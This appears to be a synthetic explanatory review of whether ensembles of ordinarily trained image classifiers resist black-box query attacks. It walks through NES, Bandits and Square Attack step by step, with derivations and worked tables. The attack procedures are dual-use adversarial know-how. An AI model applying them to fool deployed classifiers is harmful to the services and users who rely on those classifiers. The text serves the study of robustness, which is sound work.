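# How well ensembles of undefended classifiers resist black-box query attacks

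## Ensembles, query attacks and how resistance is measured

An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make it return a wrong label by changing the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the problem back to work from 1988 and to spam filters from 2004, well before researchers found it in deep neural networks. NIST still lists defence against adversarial examples among the field's well-known challenges.

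An ensemble is a group of classifiers, called its members, with a rule that combines their outputs into one prediction. Engineers build ensembles mainly because the combined prediction tends to be more accurate. Views differ on whether an ensemble of ordinarily trained classifiers, with no other protection, also resists an attacker who can only send inputs and read the outputs better than a single classifier does. One view is that it offers little protection, because to such an attacker the ensemble is just another classifier with adversarial examples close to its ordinary inputs. The other is that it makes an attack meaningfully harder.

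### Scores, margins and the size of a change

For an input $x$ and $K$ possible classes, a neural-network classifier first computes $K$ unbounded numbers $z_1(x),\dots,z_K(x)$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

A "score" can be a logit or a softmax probability. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, and it is the same for both because softmax preserves the order of the logits.

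The margin is the score $s_y$ of the correct class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} s_j(x)$$

The classifier is right when the margin is above zero and wrong when it is below. An attacker who can see the margin can therefore track their progress. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks, defines the task of an attacker who can read scores as reducing the margin to zero while keeping changes within the permitted range.

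That range needs a definition. Take an image from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled from the integers 0–255 to the range 0–1. The attacker adds a change $\delta$, itself a list of 3,072 numbers. The result counts as an adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong and the size of $\delta$ is at most the perturbation limit, $\varepsilon$. Two norms are in common use for measuring that size:

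$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, set the l-infinity limit at 8/255. An attack can therefore raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range, and can change all 3,072 values at once. Counting only whole steps, each value has 17 options, which gives roughly $10^{3780}$ candidate images (fewer if some values are already near the end of their range).

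The l2 limit instead restricts the combined size of the changes to all colour values. With an l2 limit of 1, the attacker could move a single colour value across its full range and leave the rest unchanged, or change all 3,072 by about 4.6/255 each. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and limit, and figures under different norms cannot be converted into one another.

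### What the attacker knows and sees

NIST defines white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. They can compute how each pixel affects the classifier's scores and use those gradients to change the image. Researchers study this setting mostly as a worst case. Black-box attackers know little or nothing about the target's internals, which leaves them two ways to attack.

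In a transfer attack, attackers build adversarial examples on their own models, called surrogates, and then try them on the target. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of a malware author who cannot send anything to the victim's filter before the real attempt. In a query attack, attackers send an input to the target, read the answer, adjust the input and send it again.

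Suya and colleagues also describe hybrid attacks, which use surrogate models to choose the next query. When Zheng and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet photographs, the strongest query methods they tested were hybrids. So a pure query attack is not the hardest black-box test of an ensemble.

Query attacks differ in what the target returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker uses the class scores to find changes that lower the margin. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label, and typically starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original. *Back in Black* (2021), another survey, treats the label-only setting as the most restricted, since the attacker has neither a surrogate model nor scores.

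Commercial services tend to fall somewhere between these two settings. Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*, the reference page for the output of its Vision service, documents both scored and unscored answers. Label detection returns a list of descriptions, each with a score between 0 and 1. These scores are not softmax probabilities over exclusive classes, since one image in a Google Cloud sample response gets "Street" at 0.873 and "Snapshot" at 0.852. The caller sets the maximum number of results, according to Google's client documentation, so the list can leave out most of the vocabulary. SafeSearch, which rates images for adult, violent and other content, returns only a grade on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". An attacker can therefore run something close to a score-based attack against label detection but only a decision-based attack against SafeSearch, although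 with five ordered grades instead of a single label.

Suya and colleagues call the truncated list "top-k" access and consider it the most likely case for deployed classifiers. Models from Clarifai, another vendor, return scores for at most 200 classes. The complete list of scores is more plausible when there are few classes, or when the attacker holds an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for top-k access. They adapted a strong score-based attack to the case where the model returns only the top score and allowed it 100,000 queries, but an existing label-only attack still beat it most of the time. An attacker can always ignore the extra information, so this looks like a gap in attack design and a reason for caution about applying the academic settings directly to real services.

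The query budget is the number of inputs an attacker may send while attacking one image. Rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion can keep it small. Estimates of how many queries an attack needs vary widely. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, put existing attacks at a thousand to a million queries, whereas Suya and colleagues mention many successes in under 100. The estimates differ partly because Li and colleagues were considering targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label, while the quick successes are untargeted, where any wrong label will do.

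### Three ways to combine the members

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members, and member $i$ produces logits $z^{(i)}$ and probabilities $p^{(i)}$. Averaging logits means taking the mean before the softmax, which is what Zimmer and Karame do in their ensembles:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_k^{(i)}(x)$$

Averaging probabilities means taking it afterwards:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_k^{(i)}(x)$$

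A majority vote discards the scores and counts labels, with some fixed rule for ties. The bracket below equals 1 when member $i$ picks class $k$, and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_j z_j^{(i)}(x) = k\right]$$

These rules can disagree. Here is an invented case, a picture of a cat and three members that choose among three classes:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Label |
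|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A, logits | 4 | 0 | 1 | cat |
| Member B, logits | 1 | 2 | 0 | dog |
| Member C, logits | 1 | 2 | 1 | dog |
| Mean logit | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | cat |
| Member A, probabilities | 0.936 | 0.017 | 0.047 | cat |
| Member B, probabilities | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | dog |
| Member C, probabilities | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | dog |
| Mean probability | 0.464 | 0.420 | 0.116 | cat |
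| Votes | 1 | 2 | 0 | dog |

Both averages give cat, because A is nearly certain and the other two are not. The vote gives dog, two to one.

The same arithmetic can also help the attacker. Suppose a small change to the picture lowers A's cat logit from 4 to 1.9 and leaves every other logit unchanged. A still labels the picture cat, but the mean cat logit falls to 1.30, just below the mean dog logit of 1.33. The logit-averaging ensemble now labels it dog, even though no member's label has changed.

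Logit averaging can also help the defender, because the ensemble's margin is never smaller than the average of its members' margins. In the table, the members' margins for cat are 3, −1 and −1, which average 0.33, while the ensemble's margin is 0.67. The ensemble's margin is larger because A's closest rival to cat is frog and the others' is dog, so averaging dilutes each rival. If all members had the same closest rival, the two figures would be equal.

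The rule also affects what a score-based attacker can learn. An averaged score shifts a little with almost any change to the image. Vote shares among three members change only in steps of one third, so if a service returned them, many small changes to the image would give the attacker no signal. Attacks could then fail for lack of signal even if adversarial examples were just as near as before, a situation usually called gradient masking.

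### What "undefended" and "fixed" leave out

An undefended classifier is one trained in the ordinary way, with no added protection. The term mainly excludes models given adversarial training, in which the makers generate adversarial examples and add them, correctly labelled, to the training data. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 models, most of them defended, and found the adversarially trained ones the most robust. An ensemble of such models might do well simply because its members do, so its results would not show whether combining models helps. The term also excludes classifiers protected by cleaning steps, such as JPEG compression of the input, or by monitors such as Blacklight (Li and colleagues), which flags streams of nearly identical queries.

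In the literature on defences, "ensemble" often means more than a plain combination of undefended classifiers. The benchmark of Dong and colleagues includes two ensemble defences for CIFAR-10, but neither is a plain combination. One adds a training term that pushes the members' predictions apart, and the other averages over random noise inside the model. The "deep ensembles" of Zimmer and Karame are much closer to a plain combination, because their members are trained in the ordinary way on the same full dataset and differ in their random starting weights.

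A fixed ensemble uses all its members on every input, so the same image always gets the same answer. The answer can vary if noise is added to the input, or if each query is answered by one or a few members drawn at random from a larger set. Randomness should be considered separately because it directly interferes with the attacker's search. *Closing the Gap* (2023), a paper on defences against query attacks, notes that decision-based attacks assume a deterministic classifier and are especially vulnerable to random changes of the input. Dong and colleagues likewise found randomised defences generally stronger against query attacks, but they also note that attackers can defeat them by averaging over the randomness. If a randomised ensemble resists attack for longer than a single classifier, the randomness may be the reason.

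### Counting successes and queries

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. With $N$ test images, true labels $y_i$ and attacked images $x_i'$, Dong and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(x_i') = y_i\right]$$

where $C$ is the predicted label. They count the attack success rate only over images that the classifier got right to begin with: it is the share of those that the attack turns wrong. If images that start out wrong stay wrong, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered images) times one minus the success rate. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy, facing an attack that succeeds 60% of the time, has a robust accuracy of 38%.

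Zimmer and Karame define robust accuracy a little differently. Their formula compares the labels before and after the attack and ignores the true label, so robust accuracy is one minus the success rate. If the attack changes 60% of all labels, the classifier above scores 40%, and the two-point difference between the definitions hardly matters. The difference is larger on ImageNet, where the ordinary classifier in the benchmark of Dong and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 78%. The same attack would give that classifier 40% by Zimmer and Karame's definition and 31% by the other.

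Both figures apply only to a particular attack, perturbation limit and query budget. Zimmer and Karame, for example, attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with up to 500 queries each, using Square Attack, a score-based method that tries random square-shaped changes. A stronger attack might fool the classifier on images where this one failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Dong and colleagues also found that two defences can change rank order when the perturbation limit or the length of the attack changes.

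The other common measure is the number of queries per image, as a mean or a median. Zheng and colleagues report both next to the success rate, and the mean can mislead badly without that company. In this invented example the budget is 500 queries:

| | Single classifier | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 40 | 50 |
| Image 2 | 60 | 70 |
| Image 3 | 100 | 120 |
| Image 4 | 300 | not fooled |
| Image 5 | 450 | not fooled |
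| Attack success rate | 100% | 60% |
| Mean, successful attacks only | 190 | 80 |
| Mean, failures counted as 500 | 190 | 248 |
| Median over all five images | 100 | 120 |

The attacker needed more queries against the ensemble on every image, yet the mean over successful attacks fell from 190 to 80 because the attacks on the two hardest images failed and were left out. Counting each failure as 500 queries gives the ensemble a mean of 248, which correctly ranks it as more resistant. But 248 is only a lower bound, since the attacker might have needed 501 queries for image 4, or 50,000. The median over all images avoids this problem as long as more than half of the attacks succeed within the budget.

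Dong and colleagues prefer to plot accuracy against the number of queries or iterations. In their example, one defence's accuracy drops to zero after 100 iterations and another's after 10. Both have a worst-case accuracy of zero, but the first is more resistant. An ensemble whose curve falls later but still reaches zero has only delayed the attacks, while one whose curve levels off above zero has stopped some of them, at least at the query counts that anyone has tried.

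## The case that a fixed ensemble protects little

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) outlines a generic score-based attack. The attack generates a candidate image within the perturbation limit, queries the target with it, and keeps it if the margin is lower than before. It repeats these steps until the margin turns negative or the query budget runs out. The margin is the only information it uses from the target.

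A fixed ensemble returns scores just as a single network does, and to an attacker it is one deterministic function. Suppose a company trained a single large network to reproduce an ensemble's scores exactly, and an attacker ran the same attack, with the same random numbers, against both. Every query and answer would match, so the two attacks would succeed or fail at the same point. The number of classifiers behind the scores therefore cannot protect anything by itself. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe both gradient estimation and random search as relying on exact feedback from consecutive queries, which a fixed ensemble provides.

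This argument is sound, but the ensemble is a different function from any of its members and could be harder to attack. Any protection has to come from the shape of that function, meaning how large its margins are, how steeply they fall, and how much the surface bends. The sceptical view therefore also depends on the claim that averaging does not change the shape in a way that forces the attacker to make many more queries. Whether that claim holds depends on what the attacks measure.

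### The gradient of an averaged score

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each colour value in the image. Each slope tells how fast the score rises when that value increases. Let $s_k^{(i)}(x)$ be the score that member $i$ gives to class $k$. The ensemble's score and its gradient are

$$\bar s_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_k^{(i)}(x) \qquad\qquad \nabla \bar s_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla s_k^{(i)}(x)$$

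because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. This holds for averaged logits and for averaged probabilities. If class $j$ is the ensemble's closest rival to the correct class $y$, the gradient of the ensemble's margin is

$$\nabla \bar m(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\nabla s_y^{(i)}(x) - \nabla s_j^{(i)}(x)\right)$$

Every member contributes its slope towards the same class $j$, even if its own closest rival is a different class. The ensemble's margin has a kink wherever two rival classes tie, but so does a single classifier's.

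A service that averages logits and then returns softmax probabilities does not escape this, since the attacker can undo the softmax: $\log p_y - \log p_j$ equals the difference between the two averaged logits. If the service averages probabilities and the attacker tracks the logarithm of the result, the plain average becomes a weighted one:

$$\nabla \log \bar p_y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \,\nabla \log p_y^{(i)}(x) \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{p_y^{(i)}(x)}{\sum_{l} p_y^{(l)}(x)}$$

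Confident members then count for more. In the previous section's invented cat picture, member A would get about two thirds of the weight, so the attacker's search would concentrate on the one member the prediction depends on.

The same additivity applies to the score differences that an attacker can observe. When a change of any size to the image changes the members' scores, the ensemble's score changes by the average of the members' changes. The attacker makes only one query to observe this, although the defender runs $M$ networks to answer it. Majority voting is an exception, because its vote shares change in steps and so have zero gradient almost everywhere.

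### Estimating the gradient with NES

An attacker who can only query a network can still measure its gradient by changing each colour value slightly in turn and recording how the score changes. A single step on a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries, one for each value plus one for the starting image. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives the figure as 268,204 for Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network.

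Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a general optimisation method that nudges all the values at once, in random directions. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, turned it into a query attack. Their experiments raised the probability of a chosen wrong class. Written for the margin, with $M$ members behind the scores, the steps are:

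1. Draw $n$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_n$, each a list of $d$ normally distributed numbers, where $d$ is the number of colour values. The attacker does this offline, so $M$ plays no part.
2. Query the image nudged a small distance $\sigma$ forwards and backwards along each direction. This takes $2n$ queries for one network or for fifty, and with an ensemble each answer is an average over its members.
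3. Weight each direction by the difference between its two scores and add up:
$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(x+\sigma u_i) - m(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$
As long as the closest rival stays the same, this is the average of the estimates that the attacker would have got by probing each member separately.
4. Move every colour value by a fixed amount $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the margin, $x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$. Only the signs matter. If the members' gradients partly cancel and leave a shorter average, the step is as long as before.
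5. Clip the result so that no value is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original image. Again $M$ plays no part.
6. Repeat until the label changes. Here the ensemble can make a difference, since its margin may start higher or fall more slowly, which is where the opposing case begins.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on a single Inception v3 network, with a random target class for each and an l-infinity limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of them with a median of 11,550 queries. They also made Google Cloud Vision return a wrong label they had chosen, using a variant for services that return only the top classes. Neither attack required knowing whether one network or several produced the scores.

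### How good the estimate is

The estimate in step 3 points only roughly along the true gradient. The usual measure of "roughly" is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Assume for now that the scores are free of noise and that the function is linear in the small region that the attacker probes. Assume also that the $n$ random directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each pair of queries then reveals exactly how much of the gradient $g$ lies along $u_i$, and the estimate is

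$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (g^\top u_i)\,u_i \qquad\qquad \cos^2(\hat g, g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(g^\top u_i)^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

Now extend the $n$ directions to a full set of $d$. Over the full set, the terms on the right add up to exactly 1. The directions are random, so no term is larger than another on average, and each has an expected value of $1/d$. The first $n$ of them therefore add up to $n/d$ on average, and the typical cosine is

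$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) state this result for the squared cosine in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* and prove that no other way of combining the same answers gives a higher squared cosine.

For 100 directions and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the square root is 0.18, and the standard deviation around it is about 0.012. By a result in *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024), the cosine between a single random direction and the gradient is typically only around $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018 here. NES does not make its directions perpendicular, but in so many dimensions they nearly are, so the figure for 100 directions drops only to about 0.178.

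This calculation does not depend on the number of members, so $g$ can be the gradient of one network or the average over fifty. Averaging can change the gradient's direction and length, but for a given $n$ and $d$ it cannot make the direction harder to find by random sampling.

A cosine of 0.18 means that a step along the estimate lowers a linear margin by 18% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. Measured in l2, the attacker has to travel about 5.5 times as far. Under an l-infinity limit, the signs matter most, and if the gradient's components are roughly normally distributed, about 56% of the estimated signs are right, against 50% by guessing. Even this small advantage may be useful. In an experiment in *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry set a random 20% of the signs correctly and the rest at random, which makes about 60% correct overall. A single step with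 those signs, at a limit of 0.05, made the network misclassify more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. By the same arithmetic, getting 60% of the signs right on a CIFAR-10 image would take about 290 directions. The success rate does not carry over directly to CIFAR-10, because a small surplus of correct signs has a larger total effect on a larger image. But NES takes many steps, and the errors in successive estimates partly cancel.

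The estimate's length is less reliable than its direction. With orthogonal directions, the expected estimate is only $n/d$ times the true gradient, a result that also appears in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026). This does not hurt the attacker, because the sign step discards the length.

Real targets meet the two assumptions only approximately. On linearity, Cheng and colleagues show that a one-sided score difference estimates the slope with an error of at most $L\sigma/2$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. The attacker can shrink this error by probing closer to the image. Qin and colleagues found that raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

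If the service rounds its scores, the differences between very close queries can disappear. This is one way $M$ can still affect the attack. If the members' gradients point in different directions, the averaged score changes less for the same change in input, and more of the signal is lost to rounding. Noise would also obscure small differences, but a fixed ensemble adds none, unlike one that picks members at random for each query.

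### What Bandits adds

*Prior Convictions* proves that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, the best available method for an attacker with no prior information about the gradient. But Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry point out that attackers do have some. In NES attacks on ImageNet, they found that the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients. Their attack, Bandits, exploits both regularities.

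The attacker keeps a running guess $v$ at the gradient. In each round they draw one random direction $u$ and query the classifier on two copies of the image, one nudged along $v+\delta u$ and one along $v-\delta u$, where $\delta$ sets how far apart the two guesses are. The attacker shifts $v$ towards whichever guess changes the classifier's loss more in the desired direction, in proportion to the difference. Then they move the image a small step along the new $v$, clip it to the permitted range and carry $v$ into the next round. Each round takes two queries, while NES might use a hundred or more before it moves the image.

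A formula in the paper by Cheng and colleagues gives an idea of what memory is worth. They analyse a related method in which an attacker starts from an old estimate whose squared cosine with the current gradient is $D$ and adds $q$ fresh random directions. The expected squared cosine becomes

$$D + \frac{q}{d-1}\,(1-D)$$

If an attacker starts with no gradient estimate for a CIFAR-10 image and uses 100 directions per step, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients rises from 0.18 to about 0.53 after ten steps. This assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout. Real gradients change between steps, so the gain is smaller in practice.

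The attacker exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels by storing $v$ on a coarser grid, with one value per colour for each tile of pixels. Tiles of 2 × 2 pixels reduce the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image to 768, and 100 directions then recover the tiled gradient with a cosine of 0.36. The cosine with the true gradient is lower because the tiled gradient differs from it, but tiling still improves the estimate as long as the tiled and true gradients have a cosine above 0.5.

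With a budget of 10,000 queries, Bandits and NES did as follows against a single Inception v3 network under an l-infinity limit:

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, successful attacks | Mean queries on images that NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, memory only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, memory and tiling | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The third column leaves out failed attacks, which makes Bandits with memory alone look slightly slower than NES. On the images that NES fooled, this version of Bandits needed 30% fewer queries than NES.

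Against an ensemble, both shortcuts rely on the averaged gradient persisting from step to step and being similar across neighbouring pixels. Tiling is also an average, so the ensemble's tiled gradient is the average of its members' tiled gradients. If the members' gradients are more alike in coarse features than in fine ones, averaging partly cancels the fine detail, and tiling loses less than it would against one network. That would make the ensemble easier to attack in this respect, but this is a conjecture, since Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured single networks.

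### Random search: Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. Under an l-infinity limit, the attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly raises or lowers each colour channel by the full $\varepsilon$. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were especially sensitive to this pattern. The attacker queries the striped image and records the margin.

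From then on each round uses one query. The attacker picks a square at a random position and sets each colour channel inside it to the original value plus or minus $\varepsilon$, with one random sign per channel. The attacker keeps the change only if the margin is lower than the best so far. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the share of the image that a square covers halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 rounds, and four more times after that. A share of 5% means a 7 × 7 square on a CIFAR-10 image. The attack stops when the margin falls below zero. On ImageNet it needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier l-infinity attack.

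An ensemble changes only one step of the attack, the comparison of margins. Suppose a square changes the gap between "cat" and "dog" by −0.9 in one member, +0.2 in another and +0.1 in a third. The average falls by 0.2, so the attack keeps the square, although it would have discarded it against either of the last two members alone. A square never has to lower the margin of every member. Against an ensemble, the attack keeps some squares that it would discard against a given member and discards some that it would keep, but there is no general reason for it to discard more. If scores were linear over the whole permitted range, the first square would have an even chance of lowering the margin, whatever the number of members.

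Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the stripes and squares to suit convolutional filters whose weights the attacker does not know, so the patterns are not tailored to any one network. The five networks in a convolutional ensemble therefore share the same weakness, and a pattern that lowers the margin of one will often lower the others too. Only experiments can show how far this holds when the members have different designs.

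### Does a smoother surface help the attacker?

Averaging might go further than leaving the attacker's task unchanged and actually make it easier. The reasoning starts from the bound $L$ on how fast a gradient changes. If member $i$ has bound $L_i$, the bound for the averaged score is at most the average of the $L_i$, and lower when the members bend in different places. A toy case shows the effect. Let two members' margins along some line through the image be

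$$A(t) = 2 - t + 0.5\sin(10t) \qquad\qquad B(t) = 2 - t - 0.5\sin(10t)$$

An attacker who starts at $t=0$ and always takes a small step downhill gets stuck when attacking either member alone. Against A, the first step is in the wrong direction, because A's slope at $t=0$ is +4. The average of the two margins is $2-t$, which has no dips, so every probe gives the right direction. However, the nearest boundary is slightly further away, at 2 instead of 1.65 for A and 1.90 for B.

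Two studies of other defences suggest the same, but only by analogy, since neither tested an average over separately trained networks. Qin and colleagues remark that adding random noise to many copies of the input and returning the majority prediction even helps the attacker estimate gradients more accurately. Fu and colleagues make the returned margin change in jumps because, they argue, an attacker can infer a reliable direction from any smooth stretch. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a convergence result for random search that also improves as $L$ falls, but it applies to a variant of their attack that draws a separate sign for every value inside the square.

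But researchers also regard smoothness as a protection. The defences Dong and colleagues list include training methods that penalise large input gradients or limit how fast the scores can change. The noise-averaging methods Qin and colleagues criticise come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain l2 size can alter the prediction. Fu and colleagues themselves adopt a definition of robustness that requires nearby images to get similar scores.

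The two claims are about different properties that share a name. A surface with gentle slopes protects, because the attacker has to travel further before the margin reaches zero. A surface with little curvature helps the attacker, because a direction measured at one point stays good for longer. A tilted plane can be as steep as one likes and has no curvature at all. Averaging tends to reduce both slope and curvature, and what matters for the quality of an estimate is their ratio. This is easy to see in a result from *QEBA* (2020) on attackers who see only labels. The expected cosine of their estimate also has a ceiling proportional to $\sqrt{n/d}$, and the guaranteed minimum below it worsens with

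$$\frac{L\,\sigma}{2\,\|g\|}$$

which is curvature times probe size, divided by twice the slope. If averaging halves $L$ and halves $\|g\|$, the guarantee is the same as before. The attacker gains only if the bends cancel more thoroughly than the slopes do. That seems likely when members share their broad features and differ in fine detail, as in the toy case, but nothing in the algebra forces it. So the smoothing argument makes a modest advantage for the attacker plausible without establishing it.

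### Ensembles of weak defences

The best-known statement of the sceptical view, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017), is older than all of these attacks. It tested three combinations of defences and concluded that several weak defences do not add up to a strong one. The first, feature squeezing, compares a classifier's outputs on the original image and on versions with fewer colours or smoothed pixels, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The second, "specialists+1", has one classifier for all the classes and many others for subsets of them, and uses a majority vote when they disagree. The third combined three detectors of adversarial examples that other researchers had proposed separately.

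The attacks succeeded on every image. The cost of combining shows up only in the average size of the changes, in l2:

| Combination | Images | Compared with | Size without combining | Size against the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST (handwritten digits) | colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 4.76 (+23%) |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | colour reduction alone | 0.945 | 0.601 (−36%) |
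| Specialists+1 | MNIST | one ordinary classifier | 1.38 | 2.50 (+81%) |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | no detector | 0.11 | 0.18 (+60%) |

He and colleagues considered all of these changes small and concluded that combining defences had not significantly improved robustness. They suspected that adversarial examples transfer between defences, and tested this on the detectors. Depending on the pair, between 18% and 96% of the examples built to evade one detector also evaded another.

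The specialists come closest to a fixed ensemble of undefended classifiers. To attack them, He and colleagues added up the losses of all the relevant members and followed the exact gradient of the sum, which NES would approximate. They assumed a white-box attacker, who can compute that gradient, and ran no query attacks. Their result shows that adversarial examples lie close to the original images, so an attacker with unlimited queries might find them, but it doesn't show how long the search would take. They also didn't average the scores of ordinary classifiers that had all learned the same task.

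The table can also be read less pessimistically. An 81% increase makes little difference to whether a person would notice the change, but it could determine whether an attack succeeds under a fixed perturbation limit. With an l2 limit of 2, the average change needed would be within the limit for the single classifier but over it for the specialists. There are also reasons not to rely on the 81% figure. The attack on the specialists had to make every relevant member agree on one particular wrong label, which is harder than changing the outcome of a vote. The baseline of 1.38 matches the paper's figure for attacks that accept any wrong label, so part of the increase may come from the harder goal. The drop on CIFAR-10 also suggests that the search against colour reduction alone missed better examples, since an image that gets past the combined detector would normally fool the colour-reduced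 classifier too.

A later paper, *ATHENA* (2020), disputes the general lesson. It concedes that two or three weak defences rarely cover every attack, but argues that a larger and more varied collection can make up for its members' weaknesses. The ensemble's members are classifiers trained on transformed images, so they are not strictly undefended.

*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) tests the sceptical view more directly by including a fixed ensemble for comparison. The ensemble combines four image classifiers, each of which scrambles the input with its own secret key. The evaluation used Square Attack and AutoAttack, a standard suite of white-box and black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy fell from about 98% to 1.54% in the hardest tests. Adding a fifth member made almost no difference,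 whereas selecting among the members at random kept accuracy far higher. The keys are an added defence, but they should do little against pure query attacks, because the service applies them to the attacker's images too. The result shows that averaging four or five members does not stop a strong attack at this limit. The paper gives no query counts, so the ensemble may still have slowed the attack down.

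## The case that ensembling raises the cost of an attack

The cases for and against ensembles both start from the fact that the attacker sees only the average of the members' outputs. To change the label, the attacker has to find a single change to the image that pushes the average margin below zero. If the members are sensitive to different things, a change that greatly lowers one member's margin may have little effect on the others.

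Suppose each of five classifiers loses one unit of margin when the attacker takes a unit step straight down that classifier's own gradient, and any two of the gradients have a cosine of 0.5. A unit step down member A's gradient lowers A's margin by one unit and each of the others by half a unit, so the average margin falls by 0.6. The best direction is a compromise between the members, and it lowers the average by 0.77, which is still less than the one unit a single classifier would lose. If the gradients are at right angles to one another, the best direction lowers the average by 0.45.

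This only works if the members differ. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), a paper on ensembles of adversarially trained networks, repeats the common explanation that ensembles are accurate because their members' errors cancel in the average. It adds that members with the same design and the same data would end up with the same parameters if training were a convex problem, roughly one with a single solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so different random starting weights are enough to produce different networks, but how much their gradients differ has to be measured.

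### How far the boundary moves

Assume that all $M$ members classify the image correctly, with the same margin $m$ and the same closest rival class. Assume also that each margin is linear from the image out to the decision boundary, that each gradient $g_i$ has l2 length $g$, and that any two gradients have cosine similarity $\rho$. A linear margin falls fastest in the direction opposite its gradient, by $g$ per unit of distance, so a single member's decision boundary is $m/g$ away.

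The ensemble's margin is also $m$, since it is an average of equal numbers. The squared length of its gradient is

$$\|\bar g\|^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\left(\sum_i \|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} g_i^\top g_j\right) = \frac{M g^2 + M(M-1)\rho g^2}{M^2} = g^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}$$

Dividing the margin by the length of the gradient gives the ensemble's distance to the boundary:

$$D_{\text{ens}} = \frac{m}{\|\bar g\|} = \frac{m}{g}\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}}$$

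With five members and a cosine of $\rho=0.5$ between their gradients, the boundary is $\sqrt{5/3}$ = 1.29 times as far away as for one member. If the gradients are at right angles, it is $\sqrt5$ = 2.24 times as far. If the members are identical, $\rho=1$ and the distance is the same as for one member.

| Members | Cosine 0 | Cosine 0.25 | Cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
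| 5 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 1.67 | 1.32 |
| 25 | 5.00 | 1.89 | 1.39 |
| No limit | no limit | 2.00 | 1.41 |

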